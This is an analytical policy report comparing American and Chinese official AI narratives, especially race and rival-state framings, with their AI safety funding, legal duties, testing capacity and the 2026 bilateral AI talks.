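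The broadest count is in Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They coded the 74 strategies that were publicly available and in English, counting updated versions separately.

| What the strategy contains | Strategies out of 74 | Share |
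|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 | 92% |
| Becoming an AI leader as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

A government can aim to lead in AI without describing a race. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, includes the ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub, which does not imply that coming second would be a disaster. It is also hard to test whether leadership goals predict weaker safety commitments, because four strategies in five include such a goal, leaving few without one for comparison. National security goals have the opposite problem, since only one strategy in five includes one, and they do not identify whom a government fears.

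Ethical use appears in 68 strategies, but fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation as a way to achieve their goals, which also supports the earlier warning about official vocabulary.

### How the three largest powers describe each other

Among earlier comparisons, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) came closest to coding villains. It examined the setting, protagonists and plot in 81 official documents from the United States, China and the EU, published between 2016 and mid-2023.

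The American documents present China as the main competitor and a threat to American interests and to a "free and open" international order. They focus on winning the AI race, or at least not losing it. Under the claim that race and threat narratives predict weaker safety commitments, this combination of the two is the most dangerous. The Chinese documents focus on national development and on becoming an AI superpower by 2030. They treat the United States as the leader to catch up with, but don't name it. The EU documents also describe fierce competition, but they present Europe as one of several future leaders. They treat the United States as both competitor and partner, and China as a "systemic rival" with which some cooperation is possible.

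These descriptions involve a lot of inference. In *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, an earlier paper from the same project, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) explain that explicit references to the other powers were often "few and far between". They therefore also coded vaguer phrases, such as "competitors" or "partners and allies", and inferred from context which power the writer meant. In 15 Chinese documents, they found virtually no direct reference to the United States or the EU. In one paper, China's foreign ministry urged countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", which the researchers took to be about the United States.

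That reading is probably right, but it relies on knowledge from outside the text. A strict rule could make China's narrative look friendlier than it is, because Chinese officials avoid naming countries.

The project's conclusions about an AI race also changed. In 2023, Lambach and colleagues called "AI arms race" a misnomer and thought official talk about AI had become slightly more realistic. In 2026, Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues said their results reinforced expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China. The later study's documents stop in mid-2023, so newer official texts cannot explain the change. It may reflect a fuller analysis, or the researchers may have read the same material differently after relations between the two countries worsened.

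Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues write in their summary of the article that they studied how the three powers make sense of competition "rather than examining policies or capabilities". They argue that narratives justify investment and inform policy choices, but they did not design their study to test this.

In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, a review in the MIT Science Policy Review, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) use case studies of pairs of powers to argue that the United States, China and the EU have such different national narratives that their policies clash and international cooperation suffers. They define a national narrative as a people's shared story, rooted in history, about who they are and what their government should do about technology. Such narratives belong to the macro level of the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF), unlike a race plot that a speechwriter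 can add or remove.

Yang and colleagues' argument implies that two governments could both drop their race narratives and still fail to agree, because their deeper national stories would still not match. The paper suggests looking for narrow technical areas where the powers need the same thing. But it compares only three powers, which also have competing economic interests, and case studies cannot easily show how much of the friction comes from national stories.

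### What nobody has tested

| Study | Dates of the texts | Villains | Race language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareis and Katzenbach | 2017 to 2021 | No code | Quotations, but no count |
| Bucher and colleagues | 2017 to 2020 | Fears by theme, not by culprit | Quotations, but no count |
| Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues | 2016 to mid-2023 | Motives and behaviour of rival powers | Part of each power's plot |
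| Faveri and Bhasin | 2017 to 2025 | None among the reported codes | A count of leadership goals |

None of these four studies compared its texts with what governments later spent on AI safety, required of developers or agreed with other states. Three of them could not easily have done so, because their documents predate the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and before then there was very little national safety policy to compare. The early dates are useful for testing prediction, since narratives from 2018 clearly came before safety decisions made in 2024. But many governments have changed hands since 2018, so the people who put forward the narratives are often not the people who made the decisions.

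*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Chirita and Chirita, 2026) uses topic modelling to identify how EU members frame AI, then examines how these frames relate to implementation, innovation and the labour market. The same design, with safety budgets and legal duties as the outcomes, would come close to testing whether race and threat narratives predict weaker safety commitments.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) covers the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. It codes them separately for tone, from enthusiastic to cautious, and for attention to safety and risk. One group of governments, the "Development Champions", presents AI mainly as a source of growth and gives limited attention to risk. This is consistent with a link between a government's narrative and its safety policy, but both codes come from the same documents, so they show only that governments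 that write enthusiastically about AI also write less about risk.

Nobody in this literature has coded a race plot and a rival-state villain separately across many governments, then checked whether the governments that used both later did less on safety.

### Why a strategy may hide the story

National AI strategies are obvious texts to code because most large countries have one, written on behalf of the whole government. But they may poorly represent the narratives that ministers believe or tell voters.

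Part of the reason is how officials write these strategies. One member of Bucher and colleagues' team took part in three national drafting committees over six months, and the researchers also interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies. The experts described texts meant for ministries, companies, civil society and the public all at once. In some countries, the main audience was private technology companies. The Belgian strategy includes a call for "a strong Belgian story to share with the outside world". A government that hopes to attract foreign investors and researchers has little reason to describe other countries as threats in such a document, particularly if some of the money might come from the country it fears.

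Guenduez and Mettler suggested that governments also use similar narratives to avoid blame, and what Bucher's team saw in the committees was consistent with this. A familiar narrative is easier to defend against political opponents and lobbyists than an unusual one. Some of the similarity between strategies may therefore reflect officials' caution rather than a shared view of AI.

Governments may also describe adversaries in documents other than their AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security rarely appears in AI strategies partly because governments deal with it in separate defence strategies. Their example is Canada's 2026 *Defence Industrial Strategy*, which discusses AI throughout. A reader who coded only Canada's AI strategy would miss that discussion.

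Speeches are useful evidence because a leader can be more direct than a committee. In a talk at Cambridge, Stone (2024, *International AI Narratives Research*) presented an analysis of the metaphors in 300,000 words about AI from the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Political leaders often used metaphors of building, journeys or war. Civil servants fairly consistently used the journey metaphor, with its talk of progress and challenges. Civil servants usually do much of the work on a strategy, so its language is likely to be calmer than the leader's.

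In Stone's sample, technology companies used the race metaphor most consistently, so speeches will not necessarily contain more race plots. Stone also found that advocates used war metaphors without naming a credible enemy, and that members of the public then assumed the enemy was a "foreign state actor", which a coder could easily do too.

Speeches also have exact dates, which makes it easier to tell whether a narrative came before a policy decision. A strategy may take many months to write, and decisions made during that time can shape its narrative.

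The drawback of using speeches is that leaders give many of them and adjust them to the audience. The same president may talk about rivals when addressing soldiers and about partnership at a summit. A researcher who looks for an alarming speech will usually find one, so researchers should select speeches by occasion rather than content.

A speech and a strategy are not always independent evidence. One policy adviser told Bucher and colleagues that in one country "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric" of the AI strategy. Where that happens, finding the same villain in both texts is evidence of only one person's view.

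## The United States, 2023 to 2026

American AI policy changed direction in January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. China was the main rival before and after, and mostly the same companies were building the leading models, so comparing 2023–2024 with 2025–2026 is a useful way to test whether race narratives predict weaker safety policy. The evidence is mixed. Trump's administration titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race* and cancelled the main federal safety duty, but it kept the government's AI safety institute under another name and has since asked Congress to more than double the institute's budget.

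### Race plots and villains in official texts

The obvious texts to code are Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. None has a devil-angel score below, because the coding rule allows a score only for a speech or opening section read in full. In the Action Plan's first line, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". That is still enough to record a race plot, although the line has no villain.

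Two shorter texts from 2026 are easier to code. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported Trump's response to journalists in Ireland the next day. Trump said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible, but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

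The other text is the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the safety institute's name since 2025. The submission justifies expanding CAISI by saying it will speed up innovation and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

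The codes for Trump cover only the remarks that the Associated Press quoted, and both columns are one reader's illustration.

| Item | Trump's quoted remarks | NIST's case for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The United States | NIST, including CAISI |
| Villains | "Negative forces" | None |
| China's role | Competitor | Competitor whose models need analysis |
| Regulators' role | None | None |
| Victims | None | None |
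| Race plot | Yes | Yes |
| Moral | Stay ahead of China | Pay for more testing |
| Devil-angel score | (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0 | (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = +1 |

Trump's score depends heavily on interpretation. The "negative forces" fit none of the five villain types, and a strict reader might call them opponents instead, since Trump mainly accuses them of being wrong. Without them the score is +1. A reader who thought Trump was presenting China as a threat would count one hero and two villains, which gives −0.33. The possible scores for a few sentences therefore span two-thirds of the scale. NIST's text mentions "national security threats" that tests might find in AI systems, so a reader could also count AI itself as a villain, which would lower NIST's score to 0.

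The race plot is clearer, and both texts have one. Neither has a rival-state villain under the strict rule, which requires more than calling a country a competitor.

Other members of the administration have been blunter. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", complained that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". His villain is the regulator, with China as the competitor that benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". His villain is a rival state, defined so broadly that it includes America's allies. Both quotations come from a Transformer article about the race story, so they are evidence that officials use these villains, but not of how often.

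### What changed in safety policy

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, and Congress had not replaced it by mid-September 2026. At that point Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. Superville and Tang noted that neither party's House leader had offered concrete steps.

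The other measures changed less. The scores in this table are also one reader's illustration.

| Measure | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the institute | About $10 million a year | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Federal legal duties (0 to 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Capacity to test (0 to 2) | 2 | 2 |
| International commitments (0 to 3) | 2 | 2 |

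The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI also tests leading models, so capacity scores 2 in both periods. The score for international commitments is also unchanged between periods because the United States stayed in the network of safety institutes. This score does not reflect the country's refusal to sign the Paris summit statement, which was a real change.

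The fall in legal duties fits the claim, which is stronger for duties than for budgets.

### The institute's money

The evidence on the institute's early funding is thin. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, puts it at $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, and adds that Congress rejected cuts that would have gutted the institute. The 2026 figure is better supported. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI work and allowed up to $10 million of it for CAISI. If the earlier figures are right, the institute's funding did not fall after it was renamed and the US president changed.

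Several larger sums are now in circulation, and they mean different things.

| Sum for CAISI | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | Approved |
| $27 million | Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | Proposed |
| $20 million a year | House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Permission to spend, if the bill passes |
| $100 million a year | Amendment to the House bill | Withdrawn |

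NIST counts CAISI's existing budget as $11 million, so the request would add $16 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the new total as $28 million. The extra million probably comes from an inflation adjustment that the budget submission includes in the existing budget and the slides list as new money.

The House bill would write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a later president to abolish. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it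 because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's Republican chairman also supported more funding. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately each year.

That has not happened for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the spending bill on 12 November. The committee's summary gives NIST $1.1 billion, and the House version gives it $1.3 billion, including $275 million for projects that members of Congress chose. Neither total shows what CAISI would receive. In late November, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as unsettled, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December. The increase for CAISI is therefore evidence of what the administration wants, but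 it is not yet spending.

Agencies can also leave approved money unused for a while. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million for all its AI work but committed only $38 million. It planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, more than that year's $56 million budget. Comparing yearly appropriations would not show these differences between what NIST received and what it committed or planned to commit.

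### More testing, for different reasons

The administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by ending $663 million of one-off projects. Quantum research would lose 32 percent of its funding and biotechnology 35 percent. AI was the only programme marked for an increase, all of which would go to CAISI.

NIST wants $11 million of the new money to run rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems for weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. The work would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and AI progress in the United States and abroad. NIST expects to publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 with the increase, compared with four without it. From 2029, it expects to publish twelve a year instead of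 five.

CAISI would also gain 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST listed 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, so this would be a large expansion even if all 93 were already at CAISI. Pay and benefits account for only about $5 million of the funding increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

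This is a counterexample to the simple claim that race narratives predict weaker safety commitments. NIST's submission cites the Action Plan as the reason for the expansion, so the proposal for more testing came after the race narrative. If Congress agrees, a government that openly aims for dominance will have more capacity to find dangerous AI abilities than its predecessor had.

Race narratives can also help persuade a legislature to spend public money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies NASA's budget partly by the need to win "the race against China to the Moon". The same kind of argument could help fund testing laboratories, which also need public money.

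Not all of this work clearly counts as safety policy. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does. But the $5 million for research is also meant for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", a goal vague enough to include work unrelated to safety. NIST's justification does not mention loss of human control over AI, a danger that several other countries' institutes study.

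The tests of Chinese models are also hard to classify. They could warn American users about security flaws, and the methods would work equally well on American models. They could also be useful advertising for American companies. An institute with a mandate to promote marketplace dominance has a reason to look harder for faults in foreign products than in domestic ones. NIST's only listed measure of success for the increase, the number of reports, would not show whether the institute does so, because it does not separate American from Chinese models. A report also counts whether or not the developer fixes anything.

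Growth in testing also looks small beside growth in the Pentagon's budget request for AI, which rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The 2024 request was about 180 times the institute's reported budget. Over the same period, defence companies were arguing that China was spending more.

### Federal action against state laws

States have been writing their own AI rules, and federal politicians have tried to stop them. The House's attempt at a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules failed in 2025. The Action Plan also discouraged state regulation. By June 2026 Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, were leading work on a draft law that would override many state AI laws.

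In American policy, the race narrative and deregulation are most closely connected in the debate over state AI laws. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, has argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". The group's argument is about delay, and concern about delay is how race narratives would be expected to weaken safety commitments.

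Roll Call reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would not only remove rules but also add provisions on the safety of leading models and write CAISI into law. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft on Trahan's website, provides for international coalitions on AI standards and a report on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If Congress passed a law of this kind, the federal score for legal duties could rise while people in some states lost stronger protections. Whether policy became weaker overall would depend on which state laws the federal law replaced.

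### The same rival under Biden

Biden's officials were also thinking about China, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the race story explains the change. According to Transformer, reporters at Axios wrote in January 2025 that senior Biden officials brought up China in all their background conversations, and that the administration made every move on AI to stay ahead of it. This is a summary of anonymous conversations, published as the administration was ending, and "every move" is probably an exaggeration. Still, it fits what the administration did in public. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and in his farewell address Biden insisted that America must lead in AI.

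Biden's administration was concerned about China, but it still imposed reporting duties and created a safety institute. This suggests that such concern is not enough to weaken safety policy. A supporter of the claim could reply that it covers only public narratives, and that Biden's officials mostly kept theirs private. That distinction is fair, but it weakens the proposed mechanism, because officials who privately believe that any delay could lose the race have as much reason to avoid safety rules as those who say so publicly.

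One possible explanation is that the two administrations had different ideas of what winning meant. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", which has three steps:

1. At some point AI systems can do most AI research themselves, so even a small lead grows faster and faster.
2. The leader uses these systems to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match.
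3. The leader can then disable its rivals' forces cheaply and stop their AI programmes.

According to Transformer, ideas of this kind became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If they are right, a state can win by slowing its rival down, and the obvious way to slow China is to withhold chips, which also gives the leading state more time to test its own systems. Amodei's position in September 2026 followed the same logic. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to slow down only as much as it could without China catching up, and that he had long supported blocking chip exports.

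Trump's advisers disagree about whether such powerful AI is close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Sacks took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A race for customers has no finish line, and both export controls and safety rules can reduce sales. That could explain why the Trump administration wanted fewer obligations for companies and had doubts about restricting chip exports.

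The coding rule would record "yes" for a race plot in either case. It does not record what the winner gets, which may matter more for safety policy than whether there is a race.

Expecting a decisive lead does not always make people cautious either. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes the winner can keep control of its AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who shared the doctrine's expectations, called in 2024 for a vast programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. Someone who expects a decisive lead but doubts that anyone can control the technology has a much stronger reason to test it first.

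### Timing, party and the kind of rule

The order of events also fits the claim poorly. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many American officials and investors. Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, but a model that had only just appeared is unlikely to have caused the decision. Vance's speech followed in February and the Action Plan in July. The official race narrative of 2025 therefore mostly came after the decision it is supposed to predict. The 2024 campaign may have included earlier race narratives, and a proper test would have to code those.

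Party affiliation explains the timing better. The duty disappeared when a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, and in September 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow development. But Republicans don't agree on what the race requires. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that month that losing America's edge over China would be "a national security threat", but also that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures". He named the same rival as Trump but drew a more cautious conclusion. The unanimous vote on CAISI also suggests that support for a testing body crosses party lines.

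The parties also look more alike in Congress than in the White House. Superville and Tang write that even narrow attempts to impose rules on AI have failed over the years, and they attribute this to Congress's reluctance to regulate the technology industry. Biden created the reporting duty by executive order, without Congress, and Trump removed it the same way.

The legal basis of each measure may explain more of the pattern than either story does. A president alone can cancel a duty that rests on an executive order. Congress funds the institute, which has supporters there in both parties, and its funding seems to have stayed level. If the reporting duty had been a law, Trump would have needed votes in Congress to repeal it, whatever he said about China. Two case-periods are too few to separate the effect of the president's party from that of the president's story, since both changed on the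 same day, but the safety measure that ended was the one with the weakest legal protection.

### How companies promoted the race story

Technology companies were warning Congress about China well before either period covered here. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

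The same argument has supported very different requests:

| Who used it | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

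OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the Action Plan, and invoked it in every policy proposal. One proposal concerned copyright, which has no obvious connection to national survival, so OpenAI was probably using China partly as a slogan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

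The Action Plan included faster infrastructure construction and more government purchasing of AI. That is consistent with successful lobbying, but the administration may have wanted both anyway. Andreessen Horowitz also paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill never became law, but that does not show that the warning persuaded anyone.

The evidence of access is better. Several of Trump's AI appointees came from technology investment or from companies with government contracts. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Biden's advisers had a different circle, which included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and research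 organisations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Both circles treated China as the rival, but they disagreed about export controls and regulation. Industry lobbying in general was present throughout, so it cannot explain why policy changed in 2025, but a change in which companies and funders the president listened to might.

Transformer is not a neutral source on this. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the 2018 warning about race narratives, so the argument comes from people already committed to the claim. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research organisations in the Biden-era circle. The article discloses this funding and criticises those organisations too, which makes it more credible on the facts. It gives strong evidence that companies used the race narrative, but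 its evidence that the narrative changed what officials did is mostly about personal connections and the order of events.

The events of September 2026 are hard to explain by lobbying alone. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and the president responded with much the same warning about China that Altman had given for years. Superville and Tang report that Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, told the companies they could slow down on their own by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Lobbying may well have continued to matter, since other companies and investors still opposed new rules, but the race narrative no longer depended on the people who had done most to promote it.

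## China's official narrative and the 2026 talks with the United States

In September 2026, President Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House, eleven days after telling journalists that "whoever wins AI wins". By the end of the visit, their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This suggests that race narratives do not always prevent cooperation, although neither government promised to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories. American officials talk openly about beating China, whereas Chinese officials tend to talk to foreigners about cooperation and to each other about catching up.

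### Cooperation abroad, catching up at home

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is a good example of the narrative China presents to foreigners. It was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and is on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and arguing that countries can develop it fully and safely "only through global solidarity", then makes thirteen recommendations.

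China's 2017 AI plan set goals for Chinese ministries and local governments. It discusses international competition and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This comes close to a race plot in which China starts from behind, but an ambition to lead is not enough to make a race plot. This report has no devil-angel score for the plan or for the main American strategies and speeches.

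Xi's latest public remark on AI came at a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). One reader assigned the codes below as an illustration.

| Item | Action Plan opening | Xi's remark in Shenzhen |
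|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The plan's sponsors; "all parties" | China; the United States |
| Villains | None | AI itself |
| Victims | None | None |
| Race plot | No | No |
| Moral | Cooperate on developing and governing AI | Coordinate against AI risks |
| Devil-angel score | (2 − 0) / (2 + 0) = +1 | (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = +0.33 |

The difference between the scores is not meaningful. The Action Plan also warns that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and a reader who counted AI as a villain because of this warning would give the plan +0.33 too. Xi's score comes from one sentence of paraphrase, which presents the United States as a hero on the same side as China.

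The 2017 plan came eight years before the Action Plan, so the contrast between them could reflect a change in Chinese thinking rather than a difference in audience. Xi's April 2025 address to the Politburo is a better comparison because it came only three months before the Action Plan. Both used the same phrase to warn about risks, so the warning was meant for domestic and foreign audiences alike. But the Action Plan's opening, which was written for foreign readers, leaves out Xi's call to master advanced chips.

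### Whether the United States is an unnamed villain

A text can cast a rival state as the villain without naming it, if it is clear which government the writer means. The Action Plan's opening does not point to any government. Its second recommendation is for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Anyone who knows about American chip controls will think of the United States, but other readers could not tell whom the plan blamed, or whether it blamed anyone.

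Foreign ministry spokespeople have come closer to implying a villain. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun described China as a "solution contributor" in global AI governance, which may hint that another country contributes the problems. In November, spokesperson Mao Ning objected to political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). A lenient reader would record the United States as the villain in both statements, though a strict one would record none. The lenient reader could cite the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), which adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

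Chinese state media are less discreet. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the Washington summit, they and other Chinese commentators said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in the race. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. This account describes a race in which the United States is at least an opponent. It is poor evidence of why the Americans wanted talks, though it is good evidence of what the Chinese authorities are content for people to hear.

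A coder would find a race narrative in China's state media but not in the foreign ministry's English texts, so it would be sensible to code at least one text for each audience. It would also be sensible to report the strict and lenient villain counts separately.

### Coding stories where opponents cannot publish

The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) developed through studies of disputes in which each side published its own story. In their 2022 review, Schlaufer and colleagues found only one NPF study of an authoritarian country, so there is little earlier work to guide its use on China.

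China's limits on speech reduce the number of stories a researcher can observe. In the United States, a company chief, the president and leaders of both parties in the House all took public positions on slowing AI within a few weeks of each other. A Chinese executive who thought the government's AI rules were excessive would take a risk by publicly blaming regulators. Regulators are therefore unlikely to appear as villains in Chinese texts, however much companies resent them. The framework's predictions about winning and losing sides are also hard to test when only one side can publish freely.

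Chinese plans may also differ in purpose from strategies in democracies, which are partly meant to persuade voters, companies and investors. A Chinese plan also instructs officials, who may look to it when deciding what to fund. A domestic Chinese narrative could therefore predict policy better than a Western one, since a Western agency can often ignore a minister's speech. But this would not show that the narrative caused the policy, because the same leadership usually decides both.

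Some disagreement is still visible. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, publicly complained that China had not set out a clear public agenda for its AI talks with the United States, leaving the Americans to shape much of the international narrative. The centre was criticising the government's tactics but accepted its aim of holding talks. A coder could also treat government departments as separate narrators, since they are unlikely to want the same things. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the security services and the army among the Chinese bodies involved in AI.

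### China's rules and safety bodies

China has more binding rules on AI than it probably would if it had given up safety for speed. One reader assigned these scores as an illustration.

| Measure | China, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Money | Blank |
| Legal duties (0 to 2) | 2 |
| Capacity to test (0 to 2) | 1 |
| International commitments (0 to 3) | 2 |

The score for legal duties comes mainly from the 2023 rules on generative AI. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state, and regulators can act against those that break the rules. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out security requirements for these services.

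Yet the score of 2 is generous. The 2023 rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so companies test partly for politically unacceptable content. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, even though such systems could still be dangerous. A reader interested only in severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, might score China 1.

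The political purpose of the rules also makes China a poor counterexample to the claim that race narratives predict weaker safety commitments. A government that wants to control what people read has a reason to demand tests whether or not it thinks it is in a race. Before the rules took effect, regulators loosened them by dropping blanket advance licensing. That fits the claim, but regulators may simply have wanted to help Chinese companies make money.

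Capacity is harder to judge. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It links universities and state-backed laboratories that already work on AI safety. The score is 1 because the association appears to be more of a network than a government testing body, but counting tests by its member laboratories could raise the score to 2.

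The money entry is blank because the Chinese government does not appear to publish its total yearly spending on AI safety or the association's budget. Companies' security assessments are not generally public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding they are. For China, therefore, nobody can test the spending part of the claim, and the part about legal duties rests more on what the rules require than on how officials apply them.

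The Action Plan adds little to these scores. It recommends risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems, emergency plans and ways to trace misuse. It also encourages leading countries to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. But it specifies no deadlines or funding, and most of the recommendations begin with "we need to", which leaves it unclear who should act.

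China has also tried to build international institutions. At the same 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The Action Plan favours the United Nations as the main channel and supports its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. A year later, Asia Times reported, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. On the same day, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the state planning commission and other departments issued a plan covering data, computing power and open-source development. Most of this cooperation concerns access to AI, so it would earn China few points for safety even if every project succeeded. China's score of 2 for international commitments comes instead from the talks with Washington.

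### The Washington summit

Those talks began before the autumn's sharpest race rhetoric. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, Guo announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials had already met for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

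In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he was working on an incident channel with Chinese officials (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent was therefore both one of the administration's bluntest users of the race narrative and its negotiator on AI risk.

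These discussions took place during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade setting may have made agreement easier, because each side also wanted tariff cuts. Their willingness to discuss AI could therefore partly reflect a wish for a trade deal.

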